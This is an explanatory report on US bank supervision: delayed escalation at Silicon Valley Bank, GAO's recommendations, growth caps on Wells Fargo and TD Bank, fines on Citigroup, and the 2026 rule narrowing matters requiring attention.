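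The San Francisco Fed had formal authority to set the bank's ratings, but in practice it sought agreement from Board staff, who also had to approve enforcement actions against banks of this size. The same Board staff graded the San Francisco Fed's work each year, which gave it a reason to defer to them. For 2022, the year the MOU stalled, Board staff gave the San Francisco Fed's supervision of large banks their highest grade, "Strong", and praised the team covering Silicon Valley Bank.

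Fed staff also described a broader reluctance to act. They told the reviewers that in the years after 2018, under the vice chair for supervision, they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. No written policy required this. In 2021 examiners told Silicon Valley Bank to expect an MOU about its technology, then dropped the plan because they thought policymakers would not support it. The reviewers admitted the overall effect of this shift was hard to judge.

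Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank's collapse* reported that Michael Barr, who commissioned the review as vice chair for supervision, called it a self-assessment that took an "unflinching look" at the failure. The criticism of the culture after 2018 falls mainly on Barr's predecessor, which is a reason to treat it with some care. But the reviewers also criticized Barr's own tenure, and nearly all the work on the unfinished MOU happened after he took office in July 2022.

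### The wrong findings?

Some critics of the Fed doubt that faster escalation would have saved the bank, because they think examiners were pressing it about the wrong things. They say examiners acted like management consultants, improving the bank's committees, plans and software while the danger on its balance sheet grew.

The list of findings gives these critics considerable support. The only finding about interest-rate risk was an MRA from November 2022, eight months after rates began rising. In it, supervisors criticized the bank's forecasting model, which had predicted higher interest income just as income was falling, but did not tell the bank to hold fewer long-dated bonds.

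Examiners had earlier chances to act on Silicon Valley Bank's interest-rate risk. Since 2017, the bank had on and off exceeded its own limit on how much a jump in interest rates would change the estimated value of its assets minus its liabilities. The breaches were evident in the examinations for 2020, 2021 and 2022, but examiners mentioned their concerns only in advisories and spoken remarks. A single examiner typically covered interest-rate risk and the bond portfolio, and sometimes liquidity too, in two to three weeks. The new team postponed a full examination of interest-rate risk until the third quarter of 2023 to look at governance and liquidity first, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*.

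Meanwhile, in April 2022, the bank changed its model to assume that depositors would leave their money in place for longer. Long-lasting cheap deposits become more valuable to a bank when rates rise, so on paper the new assumption offset some of the expected loss on the bonds. The bank still owned the same bonds, and by July it had removed the last of its hedges against rising rates.

The liquidity findings worked at first. In November 2021 examiners told the bank to build a better stress test, and it did. From July 2022 a binding Fed rule required the bank to hold enough liquid assets for 30 days of stress, and the new test showed that it could not readily raise that much. The gap was about $18 billion at the end of August. Supervisors could have used an MRIA to make the bank raise the money at once, but they accepted its description of the gap as "operational" and wrote in August that the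 bank had a sufficient buffer. In October the bank changed its assumptions again, which cut its estimated needs by about $13 billion.

A bank that had passed this test might still have failed. In early 2023, examiners questioned Silicon Valley Bank's assumption that many depositors would wait more than a month before withdrawing their money. The examiners' worst case added $27 billion of withdrawals over 30 days, but depositors then withdrew more than that in one day.

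The Federal Reserve accepted part of the criticism. Its reviewers wrote that supervision had been "overly focused on oversight requirements rather than the underlying risks". They also cited an outside report that the New York Fed had commissioned in 2009 and that the Fed never formally completed. That report criticized a shift toward reviewing banks' risk processes instead of the risks, and delays caused by a culture of consensus. Examiners at Wells Fargo had made a similar mistake by focusing on process when they reviewed complaints.

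The draft MOU is probably the best evidence for the critics. It covered the board and senior management, risk management, technology, liquidity, vendors and internal audit, but had no separate heading for interest-rate risk. If the Fed had delivered it in September 2022, the bank would have had to improve many programs, but it would still have owned bonds that had already lost much of their value.

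Earlier action could have made more difference. The reviewers thought the May 2022 findings were severe enough to justify an enforcement action limiting the bank's risk-taking while it fixed its problems. In late 2021, before the Fed began raising rates, the bank could still have sold bonds or kept its hedges at a modest cost. But faster escalation alone would not have been enough, because examiners also needed to see the interest-rate problem by then, and they did not consider it a material risk until late 2022.

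### First NBC Bank

The policy shift after 2018 cannot fully explain slow escalation, because the FDIC had made much the same mistake years earlier. First NBC Bank opened in New Orleans in November 2006. The FDIC examined it in July 2009 and sent it a "matter requiring board attention", the agency's version of an MRA at the time, in early 2010. More followed, and the board did not resolve the issues. The bank failed in 2017, costing the FDIC nearly $1.0 billion.

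Haslett and Duren report in *Reconsidering regulatory warnings* that the FDIC's inspector general called these warnings "largely ineffective" and concluded that First NBC should have been under an MOU as early as 2010. An MOU might not have saved the bank either, but it would have prepared the way for a binding order, and the FDIC had about seven years to take that step. Supervisors at Silicon Valley Bank could at least say that events moved faster than they could.

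In August 2023 the FDIC told examiners to consider an enforcement action whenever a bank had not corrected a board-level finding by the end of an examination cycle. An examiner who decided against one had to justify that in writing. Had this policy applied to First NBC, examiners would have had to record a reason for waiting by about 2011 and a new one in each later cycle. The policy makes repeated delay easier to notice, though it does not force anyone to act.

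### What GAO recommended

For its November 2024 report on escalation, GAO reviewed findings at 60 banks and interviewed 109 examiners. It found that all three agencies generally explained their findings to banks well, and that the OCC escalated according to its own procedures, but it found weaknesses at the Fed and the FDIC. For example, the Fed was slow to act on another large bank, as it had been with Silicon Valley Bank's MOU. It downgraded that bank in June 2022 and took about ten months to issue an informal action.

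One of GAO's concerns was that the Fed lacked binding standards on governance and risk management for the banks it supervises. Fed examiners could measure Silicon Valley Bank against guidance, but under a 2021 rule the Fed may not bring an enforcement action merely because a bank departs from it. The OCC has had enforceable standards for large banks since 2014. Fed officials answered that they could already act against any unsafe or unsound practice, and that large holding companies were subject to binding rules on governance.

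GAO thought the gap may have contributed to the delay. That is plausible but hard to reconcile with how the Fed used the rules it had. More rules would not have helped examiners who were unwilling to use them. The bank was apparently breaking the 30-day liquidity rule, and for most of 2022 its holding company lacked the chief risk officer that another rule required. Supervisors cited neither violation. They decided to wait on the missing risk officer because the bank was looking for a replacement.

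GAO's other recommendation to the Fed would make intervention depend less on examiners' willingness to act. Section 166 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Fed to write a rule for intervening early at large financial companies, based on measures such as liquidity as well as capital. The rule was due in January 2012, and the Fed proposed one that year but never finished it. Officials told GAO that other rules now serve much of the same purpose, and that automatic triggers can backfire. A bank that expects to be punished for drawing on its liquid assets may hoard them in a crisis, when it should be using them. Traders could also push a market price toward a trigger if they knew what action would follow.

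These are good objections to particular triggers, but they do little to excuse missing a deadline by more than a decade. A trigger tied to the 30-day test would have required the Fed to act in the summer of 2022. It would also have needed safeguards against banks changing their own assumptions, as Silicon Valley Bank did that October.

GAO was concerned about who at the FDIC had the final say over examination findings. Examiners at two of the four banks it asked about said managers had substantially changed or deleted findings without consulting them. One examiner in charge learned of deletions only when they saw the final report. GAO also wanted the FDIC to consider rotating the case managers of large banks, who can work with the same bank for years and become too close to it. The FDIC disagreed, saying that case managers work in regional offices and are themselves a check on examiners who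 grow too friendly with a bank.

| Agency | GAO's recommendation | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fed | Decide whether to adopt binding standards on governance and risk management | Open at GAO's last update; the Fed said in May 2025 that it was assessing its options |
| Fed | Finish the early-intervention rule | Open |
| FDIC | Track all supervisory recommendations centrally | Done in 2025 |
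| FDIC | Make managers consult the examination team before changing findings at large banks | Done, according to Legis1 |
| FDIC | Consider rotating the case managers of large banks | Open |

The change on consulting examiners was the only priority recommendation the FDIC had completed over the previous year, according to Legis1, a news site on Congress. GAO still wanted the agency to rotate its case managers, ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that June. The Fed had implemented none of GAO's priority recommendations to it since May 2025, according to *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), GAO's letter of June 25 to the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh. The early-intervention rule was by then more than 14 years late.

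## Citigroup and TD Bank: growth limits after Wells Fargo

The Fed never finished the rule that would have made it intervene early at troubled banks. The OCC tried to make escalation predictable in another way, by telling large banks in advance what would happen if they kept missing deadlines. In 2023 it added growth limits like the one on Wells Fargo to its procedures, and in October 2024 it imposed one on TD Bank. Citigroup never received one, although it had been under regulatory orders since 2020 and was behind schedule.

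### Hsu's four levels

On January 17, 2023, Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, gave a speech at the Brookings Institution called *Detecting, Preventing, and Addressing Too Big To Manage*. The combined assets of the five largest US banks had grown from roughly $3 trillion twenty years earlier to over $12 trillion. Hsu argued that beyond some size, a bank has more control failures than any executives could prevent, and that new executives or more compliance staff will do little good. He said such a bank has to become simpler by selling businesses or closing operations.

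Several of Hsu's warning signs fit Wells Fargo. Large banks tend to judge problems in percentages, so a fault that affects a fixed number of customers seems half as important once the bank has doubled in size. Examiners had made the same mistake about the dismissals at Wells Fargo. Large banks also tend to blame a "bad apple" instead of checking whether other units have the same problem. Other warning signs are examiners repeatedly finding more faults than the bank's own auditors do, and executives treating the findings as nitpicking, sometimes with eye rolls that Hsu had seen in person.

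The difficulty is to tell a bank that is too big to manage from one that is merely badly managed, which the two parties on the House Financial Services Committee could not agree on in the case of Wells Fargo. Hsu proposed to let the bank's own record decide, through four levels of escalation:

1. Examiners issue an MRA, and the bank gets time to correct the fault.
2. If a significant fault remains, the OCC issues a public order, sometimes with a fine.
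3. If the bank misses the deadlines it agreed to, or new things go wrong, the OCC considers restricting its growth, its activities or its payouts to shareholders.
4. If the bank still does not fix the fault, the OCC considers making it sell businesses.

Hsu argued that repeated failures by a bank would be "presumptive evidence" that it was at the limits of its manageability. He thought a breakup was practical because the largest US banks must already identify businesses they could sell quickly when they prepare "living wills" in case they collapse.

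Wells Fargo's history weakens this argument, because repeated failure may show only that a bank has the wrong managers. By Hsu's logic, Wells Fargo was ready for a breakup in early 2020, after two years under the asset cap. Yet it finished the required work under a new chief executive, at almost the same size but with a smaller mortgage business.

The four levels make more sense as a threat, because a bank that had read Hsu's speech would at least know the likely next step if it stalled.

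### The appendix on persistent weaknesses

On May 25, 2023, the OCC put much of this into its enforcement manual as Appendix C. The appendix applied mainly to large banks and to others with highly complex operations. A bank could show "persistent weaknesses" in any of these ways:

- For more than three years, its overall or management rating was 3 or worse, or examiners had at least three times judged its management of some risk weak or insufficient.
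- It did not complete every correction in a formal enforcement action on time.
- It had several enforcement actions issued or outstanding within three years.

The OCC had a presumption in favor of increasingly severe action against a bank whose weaknesses continued, recurred or grew over a long period. It could restrict the bank's growth, overall or in particular areas, and limit its activities or dividends. It could also require more capital, more liquid assets or more spending on neglected operations. If none of that worked, the OCC would consider making the bank reduce its assets, sell subsidiaries or business lines, or leave some markets.

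Under the appendix, the longer a bank's problems lasted, the stronger the case for tougher action. An official who wanted to wait, as examiners had at Wells Fargo, would have been arguing against the OCC's stated policy. But the OCC promised only to "consider" the most severe measures, and it set no deadline for a growth limit to work.

The August 2026 manual no longer has the appendix. According to the OCC, an order may still restrict a bank's growth or make it dispose of assets, as section 1818 allows, and the OCC still considers a more severe order when a bank breaches one. But the manual no longer defines persistent weaknesses or presumes that sanctions should become more severe the longer those weaknesses continue. It now mentions forced sales of subsidiaries only for special cases, such as banks that are short of capital.

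Under the new manual, an order should also contain only the requirements necessary to correct the fault. A growth limit fits this principle awkwardly, because it only puts pressure on the people who can repair a bank's data systems. The OCC could still limit another bank's growth, but its officials would have to justify doing so from scratch.

### Citigroup: fines instead of a cap

On October 7, 2020, the OCC fined Citibank, Citigroup's main bank, $400 million over long-standing failures in risk management, internal controls and data governance, meaning the bank's ability to produce reliable figures about its own business. The Fed issued a parallel order against Citigroup, the holding company. The public had seen an example of what weak controls can lead to two months earlier, when Citibank mistakenly sent almost $900 million of its own money to lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company.

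The OCC's order required Citibank to get the agency's agreement before any significant acquisition, but the bank could still grow by taking deposits and making loans. The OCC also reserved the right to restrict the bank's business further, or to require changes among its executives and directors, if progress was too slow.

Because progress was too slow, the OCC fined Citibank another $75 million in July 2024, and the Fed fined Citigroup $60.6 million. The OCC also amended its order to require the bank to set up a process for checking that it was devoting enough resources to the overdue work. Hsu said the bank had made meaningful progress, including in simplifying itself, but had persistent weaknesses, particularly in its data.

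By the OCC's own criteria, Citibank seemed to warrant a harsher sanction. It had not carried out a formal order on time, one of the signs listed in Appendix C, and missed milestones were Hsu's standard reason for considering a growth limit. The $75 million fine is also hard to describe as "increasingly severe", since the previous one was $400 million. Senator Elizabeth Warren unsuccessfully urged the OCC in October 2024 to restrict Citigroup's growth.

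Supervisors rarely explain why they do not impose a sanction, so the reasons here are partly inferred. The best explanation is probably that Citigroup was already shrinking in the way Hsu wanted. In *Citi's overseas retreat advances with sale of Polish business* (2026), Kline reported that the group had sold ten retail-focused businesses abroad in five years. Hsu's final level was forced simplification, and there was less reason to force it on a bank that was simplifying voluntarily. A cap would also have put less pressure on a bank that was selling businesses than on one that wanted to expand.

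The public case for a cap was also weaker. Citigroup's faults were serious, but they mostly concerned systems that customers never saw, unlike Wells Fargo's fake accounts. Even so, sparing Citigroup a cap was not clearly right. If a bank can avoid a growth limit by making some progress, the threat of one is weaker than Hsu's speech implied.

The OCC withdrew the 2024 amendment in December 2025 but left the 2020 order in place. According to PYMNTS's *Citi Readies Audit to Seek End of Federal Oversight and Speed Growth* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report, Citi aimed to give regulators an internal audit by the first quarter of 2027, hoping they would then lift the orders. By then the orders will have lasted more than six years, nearly as long as the Wells Fargo cap.

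*Citi sees Q3 profit jump as wealth unit books record $38B* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the orders have weighed on the group's growth since 2020. Even so, profit rose in the third quarter of 2026, and the wealth business attracted a record amount of new client investments. The OCC's say over acquisitions may matter more now that Citigroup is in better shape. Law360's *Citi Should Be Shrinking, Not Shopping, Sen. Warren Says* reports that Warren told the bank its size and past compliance troubles should make it reconsider a major purchase.

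### TD Bank: a cap in the first order

TD Bank is the US arm of Toronto-Dominion, Canada's second-largest bank. On October 10, 2024, it pleaded guilty to several charges and agreed to pay more than $3 billion to settle criminal and regulatory cases over its failure to stop money laundering. Hundreds of millions of dollars from drug trafficking and other crimes had passed through the bank, some of it to cartels in Mexico and China, according to American Banker's *TD Bank settlement shows that asset caps are here to stay*.

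The OCC's part of the settlement was a $450 million fine and a consent order against TD's two US banks. In the order, the OCC found "significant, long-standing, systemic breakdowns" in how the banks monitored transactions, and repeated failures to deal promptly with highly suspicious activity. Federal law requires the OCC to issue a cease-and-desist order in certain cases of this kind, so TD could expect one, but the law does not require an asset cap.

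The OCC justified the cap much as the Fed had in 2018, saying that TD had "pursued growth" without making sure its controls were adequate. Hsu had described growth limits as a response to a bank's failure to comply with an order, but the OCC imposed TD's limit in the same document as the order. It probably did so because the case was so serious. TD had failed to act on warning signs for years, and giving it another chance before limiting its growth would have been hard to defend after a guilty plea. Three months earlier, the OCC had only fined Citibank for being late in complying with an existing order.

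The cap limits the two banks' combined assets to their September 30, 2024 level, which TD Bank Group (2024) gave as $434 billion. TD's securities business and its operations in Canada and elsewhere are exempt, whereas the Wells Fargo cap covered the whole company. These exemptions let TD executives reassure investors that the group could still grow on Wall Street and in Canada, American Banker reported.

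The formulas for Wells Fargo and TD both average two quarters. For Wells Fargo, the Fed used average assets over each quarter, while for TD, the OCC uses the total assets on the banks' balance sheets on the last day of each quarter. TD's first test, on March 31, 2025, therefore averaged its assets on that day and on December 31, 2024.

This makes TD's test more sensitive to chance. A $5 billion deposit held for two days around the end of June would add about $55 million to the figure under the Wells Fargo formula and $2.5 billion under TD's. TD's test is also easier to evade, although examiners would presumably notice if the bank sold assets at the end of every quarter.

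TD's two U.S. banks also need the OCC's agreement to open a branch or enter a new market. Before either bank pays a dividend, its directors must certify that it has put enough money and staff into correcting the problems. Neither bank may rehire anyone who took part in the misconduct.

TD responded by saying it would leave some US businesses and reduce the two banks' assets by about 10 percent, partly through sales. That would bring their assets down to about $391 billion, leaving $43 billion of room under the cap that TD could use for more profitable loans.

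### What a missed deadline could cost

Wells Fargo faced only a vague threat of "additional restrictions" if it delayed, but the OCC specified a restriction in TD's order. If the banks miss the deadline for complying with the whole order, a deputy comptroller may make them cut their assets by up to 7 percent, and by up to another 7 percent for each further year they fail to comply. The OCC calculates each cut from the banks' assets in the most recent quarter, so the dollar amounts get smaller as the banks shrink. The table shows the largest possible cuts for a bank that starts at the cap.

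| Cut | Assets before ($ billion) | Largest cut ($ billion) | Assets after ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 434.0 | 30.4 | 403.6 |
| Second, a year later | 403.6 | 28.3 | 375.4 |
| Third, another year later | 375.4 | 26.3 | 349.1 |

After three cuts the banks would have lost about $85 billion in assets, or 19.6 percent. They would also have to act quickly. If the OCC notified TD on January 3, 2028, that it had missed the deadline, TD would have until February 2 to submit a plan for the cut. If the OCC accepted the plan on March 3, TD would have 60 days, until May 2, to shed up to $30 billion in assets.

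This clause addresses a weakness of the Wells Fargo cap. A fixed limit puts little pressure on a bank that does not want to grow, as Wells Fargo found when loan demand was weak. A forced cut would hurt the bank in any market, but it could also hurt customers, since a bank that has to shed $30 billion in two months may stop lending to them. The OCC can choose a smaller cut or none at all, and would probably be reluctant to order a large one in a recession.

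The clause gives TD no automatic credit for shrinking early. At $391 billion, the bank would still face a first cut of up to $27 billion, which would take it to about $363 billion. The order also does not make the lower total the new ceiling, so on a literal reading TD could cut its assets and then grow back to $434 billion. The OCC could prevent that through the plan it has to approve.

Outsiders also can't tell when the OCC could act on the threat, because the order leaves the compliance deadline to an action plan that TD writes and the OCC approves. That gives TD a reason to propose a late deadline, so the strength of the clause depends on how firmly examiners negotiated.

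### How the three cases compare

| | Wells Fargo | Citigroup | TD Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main order | Fed, February 2018 | OCC and Fed, October 2020 | OCC, October 2024 |
| Trigger | Sales abuses and old faults in governance that the company had not fully corrected | Long-standing faults in risk management and data | Failed controls against money laundering |
| Limit on growth | Two-quarter average of average assets may not exceed the total at the end of 2017 | No asset cap, but the OCC must agree to significant acquisitions | Two-quarter average of quarter-end assets may not exceed the total on September 30, 2024 |
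| If the bank is late | The Fed may add unspecified limits | The OCC may restrict business or require new managers | The OCC may order cuts of up to 7 percent a year |
| Exit | Cap could end after the first outside review, before the rest of the order | No cap to lift; the orders remain until the agencies end them | Cap ends with the whole order |

No sanction tightens automatically in any of the three cases. TD's order comes closest because it sets the size of the cut in advance, but a deputy comptroller still has to decide to impose it. The same official can also suspend the cap temporarily in "unusual circumstances at the Bank". The deputy comptroller can make either decision alone, whereas the Fed's governors had to vote in public on lifting Wells Fargo's cap.

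The conditions for lifting TD's cap are stricter on paper than Wells Fargo's were. The cap stays until the banks have complied with every article that requires action and the OCC has ended the order. The OCC must also see the corrections work for long enough to show that they last. This gives the banks a reason to finish all the required work, but it could leave a growth limit in place because of one minor unfinished task.

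Since August 2026, however, the OCC has required only "substantial compliance" to end an order. It can also amend or waive any part of TD's order in writing, so it could release TD from the order sooner than the 2024 text suggests.

TD had not finished its own corrective work by December 2026. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026) reported that the bank expected to finish in calendar 2027 and was turning to checks on whether the changes worked. The cap almost certainly still applied, because it lasts as long as the order. TD had spent $561 million on the repairs in 2026, more than the OCC's fine, and expected to spend $350 million to $400 million the following year.

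The cap has not stopped TD from making money or planning to expand in the United States. Place (2026) reported rapidly growing US profits and plans for 100 new branches in *For TD Bank, US is source of both profits and headaches*. TD wants to open the branches by the end of 2028, if regulators approve. The OCC's control over new branches therefore gives it a second way to penalize delay, much easier to use than a forced sale of $30 billion in assets.

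## The 2026 rule that raised the threshold for warnings

Between October 2025 and November 2026, all three federal bank supervisors made it harder for their examiners to issue a warning. The OCC and the FDIC did so through a joint rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) on September 1 and effective November 2. The rule is the first regulation to define an unsafe or unsound practice, and it sets a new standard for MRAs. It applies to 986 institutions under the OCC and about 2,700 under the FDIC. The Fed made similar changes through internal guidance.

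The OCC and the FDIC want examiners to focus on serious financial risks and spend less time on policies, processes and documentation. They cited the March 2023 failures of Silicon Valley Bank and other large banks as evidence that this change is needed.

### "Likely" and "reasonably expected"

Congress made unsafe or unsound practices a ground for enforcement orders but never defined them. Courts have often used a description that John Horne, then chair of the agency that supervised savings institutions, gave Congress in 1966. He described them as conduct contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation, whose "possible consequences" included abnormal risk or loss to the institution, its shareholders or the insurance funds.

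The two agencies kept the first half of this description and tightened the second. The consequences must now be likely, and the harm must be material and either affect the bank's finances or threaten the Deposit Insurance Fund, from which the FDIC repays depositors of failed banks. The MRA standard is lower. The table compares both standards with the thresholds that Guynn and Williams set for the Fed in April 2026.

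| Measure | Risk of future harm | Harm already done | Violations of law |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCC or FDIC order over an unsafe or unsound practice | The practice "is likely to" cause material harm if it continues | Material | A separate ground for an order |
| OCC or FDIC MRA | The practice "could reasonably be expected to" cause material harm if it continues, under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions | Material | An actual violation of a banking law is enough |
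| Fed order over an unsafe or unsound practice | An "abnormal" probability of "abnormal" harm | Abnormal | A separate ground for an order |
| Fed MRA or MRIA over safety and soundness | A "significant" probability of "significant" harm | Significant | Outside this test |

Larkfield, the hypothetical bank, did not check whether borrowers had pledged the same car loans twice. Suppose examiners in February 2027 see a one-in-five chance that a large borrower has done so. They can issue an MRA because a serious loss is foreseeable, but the OCC would struggle to justify an order because few people would call that loss likely. Once Larkfield has lost $350 million, the OCC no longer has to show that harm is likely, because it has already happened.

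Some commenters wanted "likely" to mean a chance of at least 51 percent. The agencies refused to set a percentage, or a period within which the harm must occur, because they thought nobody could estimate such odds precisely. They said only that the harm must be more than speculative or merely possible. That standard leaves room for judgment, and for argument if a bank contests an order.

They defined financial harm more specifically, as losses or other damage to capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. That list includes every component of the CAMELS rating except management, which was the main problem at Wells Fargo. Bad management can still justify an MRA, but examiners must connect it to one of the other five components or to a violation of law.

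The threshold for material harm is also lower at riskier or more complex banks, where examiners may look at individual business lines. At a community bank, they look at the institution as a whole. The same percentage of capital can matter far more to the financial system at a larger bank, since 1 percent is $1.5 billion at a bank with $150 billion in capital and only $500,000 at one with $50 million. Some commenters still found the approach backwards because a small bank has less to fall back on. The agencies declined to publish size bands, so each bank has to guess its own threshold.

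### Violations and observations

An MRA can also rest on a violation that poses no danger to the bank's finances. The regulation allows this for any actual violation of a banking or banking-related law, but the agencies intend to use MRAs only for "substantive" violations, which must meet at least one of four tests:

- they form a pattern or are systemic;
- they have, or could reasonably be expected to have, more than a minimal effect on the bank's finances, the accuracy of its records or its customers;
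- they require, or could reasonably be expected to require, more than minimal repayments;
- they involve misconduct or self-dealing by insiders.

The restriction to substantive violations is a policy and not part of the regulation's text, so a later head of either agency could relax it without writing a new rule.

A bank must still correct lesser violations, but the OCC forbids its examiners from asking for a correction plan or tracking whether the bank has made the correction. The FDIC kept more leverage, because its examiners may cite a violation in an MRA if they return and find it uncorrected.

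For any other weakness, examiners can offer only a supervisory observation. One commenter asked the agencies to let examiners turn an observation into an MRA if a bank repeatedly ignored it. The agencies refused because they want the bank to decide how to improve its operations unless an MRA or an order requires a change. A bank can therefore ignore the same observation repeatedly. The observation becomes an MRA only if the bank or its environment changes enough for the weakness to meet the full standard.

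The agencies had planned to apply the new definition to individuals too, but realized that this could protect careless employees of large banks. A loan officer who loses $50 million has not materially harmed a bank that earns $20 billion a year, and could move to a small bank and do the same there. So the agencies kept the older, broader standard for individuals.

*OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) also reports limits on "lookbacks", in which a bank searches its old records for more cases of the same fault. OCC examiners may now require a lookback in an MRA only for reasons such as substantial harm to consumers, a pattern of violations or widespread fraud, and a deputy comptroller must approve it. A lookback for suspicious activity that a bank failed to detect or report normally may not cover more than one year. At TD Bank, where anti-money-laundering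 controls had failed for much longer, a one-year search would have missed most of the problem, though the OCC allows exceptions in special circumstances.

### The Fed's version

On October 29, 2025, Aiken and Williams told the Fed's supervision staff to expect a "significant shift" in how it worked (*Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, 2025). They were passing on the priorities of Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision. They said the standards for findings and orders would change, but did not yet define the new ones.

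Guynn and Williams supplied the definitions six months later. "Abnormal" harm is substantially greater than normal or significant harm. That is hardly more precise than "likely", but they added two concrete tests for significant harm. An estimated loss meets the first if it would leave the bank less than well capitalized, even if the shortfall appears only when the bank values its assets at current prices. It meets the second if it would drain a significant amount of cash within a short time. The first test would probably have caught Silicon Valley Bank, which had the top rating for capital while its bonds were losing value.

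Aiken and Williams had already barred Fed staff from keeping a finding open to see whether a correction lasts. The ban applies to old and new findings, so it should shrink the backlog. In October, Aiken and Williams still expected staff to monitor the correction after closing a finding, but Guynn and Williams left that instruction out.

In April the Fed also became more lenient toward banks that find their own problems. If a bank identifies a problem that would justify an MRA or MRIA on safety grounds and promptly starts a reasonable fix, staff should normally record only an observation. This gives banks a reason to look for problems and report them. But a bank is free to ignore an observation, so examiners may have to start again with a formal finding if the fix stalls.

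The Fed's changes are easier to reverse. A new vice chair could have the memo rewritten in a week, whereas the OCC and the FDIC would have to propose a new regulation and consider public comments.

### The case for fewer MRAs

Findings about paperwork can take examiners' and bank managers' limited time away from larger risks. One commenter said that a high percentage of findings concern nonfinancial risks and that bank employees spend more and more time meeting examiners' demands. Silicon Valley Bank fits this complaint because it had many findings on technology and only one on interest-rate risk.

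The agencies believe that examiners could have used the new MRA standard to act in time at Silicon Valley Bank, because a large rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable throughout 2022. They are probably right, but examiners could also have acted under the old standard, and they did so only in November 2022. The new rule forbids examiners to write warnings about committees, but it will lead to earlier warnings about risks such as bond holdings only if examiners use the time they save to look harder at the balance sheet.

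The OCC expects the reduction in MRAs to save its banks more than $100 million a year on consultants, staff and technology. Spread over 986 institutions, $100 million comes to about $101,000 each. One large bank failure can outweigh savings of that size. First NBC Bank's failure cost the insurance fund about as much as the banks would save in ten years. However, the savings could be well above $100 million a year, and nobody knows whether the rule will cause any failures.

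One commenter also made a legal argument for restraint, that the power to issue MRAs comes only from section 1818, the enforcement statute. If so, an examiner who demands a correction without finding an unsafe practice or a violation is giving an order that Congress did not authorize. Because the order is private, a court is unlikely to review it. Another commenter complained that MRAs had moved policymaking from public rulemaking into private supervision of one bank at a time.

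The agencies rejected the first argument. They wrote that matters requiring attention (MRAs) rest on their "visitorial" powers, a supervisor's old authority to inspect a bank and its affairs. They cited Supreme Court decisions that interpreted these powers broadly. They also cited instructions for examiners on writing up MRAs that date from 1951, 15 years before Congress authorized supervisors to issue cease-and-desist orders.

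This history is good evidence that examiners may tell a bank what is wrong with it, but weaker evidence that they may require the bank to act. The agencies concede that leaving an MRA uncorrected is not, by itself, an unsafe or unsound practice. Raising the threshold does not settle whether examiners may require corrections, because if they lack that power, they lack it for large risks as well as small ones.

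### The case against, and AI-enabled attacks

Critics of the rule think examiners will now have to wait too long to act. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, a group of senators argued that the word "material" would stop supervisors from addressing problems before they get worse. In a press release, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) added that MRAs are not enforcement actions. That is a fair point against treating a warning almost as strictly as an order, but it also supports those who doubt that an MRA can be binding.

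The same group worried about disasters that are individually improbable, according to American Banker's *Warren targets narrowed bank risk oversight proposal*. This objection is stronger against the standard for orders, which requires likely harm, than against the one for MRAs, which requires only that harm be foreseeable. If a bank takes a risk with a 5 percent chance of destroying it, an order may come too late. The agencies responded by pointing to the separate test for the insurance fund. They gave the example of a bank with no workable plan for raising cash in a crisis, which may be in no trouble today but is more likely to fail under stress.

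Some commenters argued that weak policies and procedures are early signs of financial trouble. The agencies replied that these commenters had not demonstrated the link and that it did not match the agencies' own supervisory experience. Yet the OCC concedes in its cost estimate that the new MRA standard could delay the discovery of risks and, in extreme cases, contribute to a bank's failure. It considers this unlikely because examiners will concentrate on the most dangerous problems. Americans for Financial Reform's *Letters to the Regulators* (2025), however, predicted that emerging risks would grow into failures and bailouts. Neither side offered much evidence about how often governance failures lead to losses.

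In October 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked all three agencies to withdraw the changes (Bracken, 2026, *Financial agency rule changes leave banks open to cyber threats, Elizabeth Warren warns*). She warned that a higher threshold for issuing and escalating criticism could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. In an earlier letter to the Treasury secretary, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in June, Warren had pointed to cuts in the number of bank examiners and to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic AI model that can find and exploit hidden flaws in software.

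Six people said banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, 2026). Bowman wanted boards and managers to work actively to prevent cyber incidents, but thought oversight should vary with a bank's size and complexity (Campbell, *Bowman*, 2026).

The rule leaves examiners more room here than Warren's warning suggests. The agencies cited outdated operating systems and slow software updates as examples of weaknesses that other controls may not offset and that attackers commonly exploit. Such a weakness can justify an MRA if the potential harm is serious enough. As AI makes flaws easier to find, harm from an unpatched system becomes easier to foresee, so the standard becomes easier to meet. The OCC can send a notice of deficiency, its private demand for a plan, for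 serious or repeated technology faults that are not likely to cause material financial harm.

Warren's objection is stronger when the danger is harder to prove. For example, a bank may have no complete list of its software, or may never have tested its backups. Examiners might once have issued an MRA over either fault because it was bad practice. Now they must explain how it could materially harm the bank, and if they can't, they can offer only an observation. An attacker with a capable AI model may find the weakness before examiners can show how it could cause that harm.

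### Wells Fargo's findings under the new rule

Most of the OCC's early findings on sales practices at Wells Fargo would probably no longer qualify as matters requiring attention under the 2026 rule.

| Finding | Would it qualify today? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| March 2010: no single system for handling complaints | Probably not | A process fault, with no proven violation and little money at stake |
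| 2014: no program for managing the risk of unfair or deceptive practices | Probably not | It concerned violations that might happen, and an MRA needs an actual one |
| 2014: executives' pay did not reflect serious failures of risk management | Probably not | No clear effect on the bank's finances |
| April 2015: no framework for overseeing branch sales | Probably not | A governance fault, unless examiners tied it to falsified accounts |
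| June 2015: bad tone at the top, weak oversight and poor auditing | Not on their own | Examiners could require the repairs in an MRA about falsified accounts |
| Never issued: employees were falsifying account records | Yes | Actual violations that formed a pattern and affected both records and customers |

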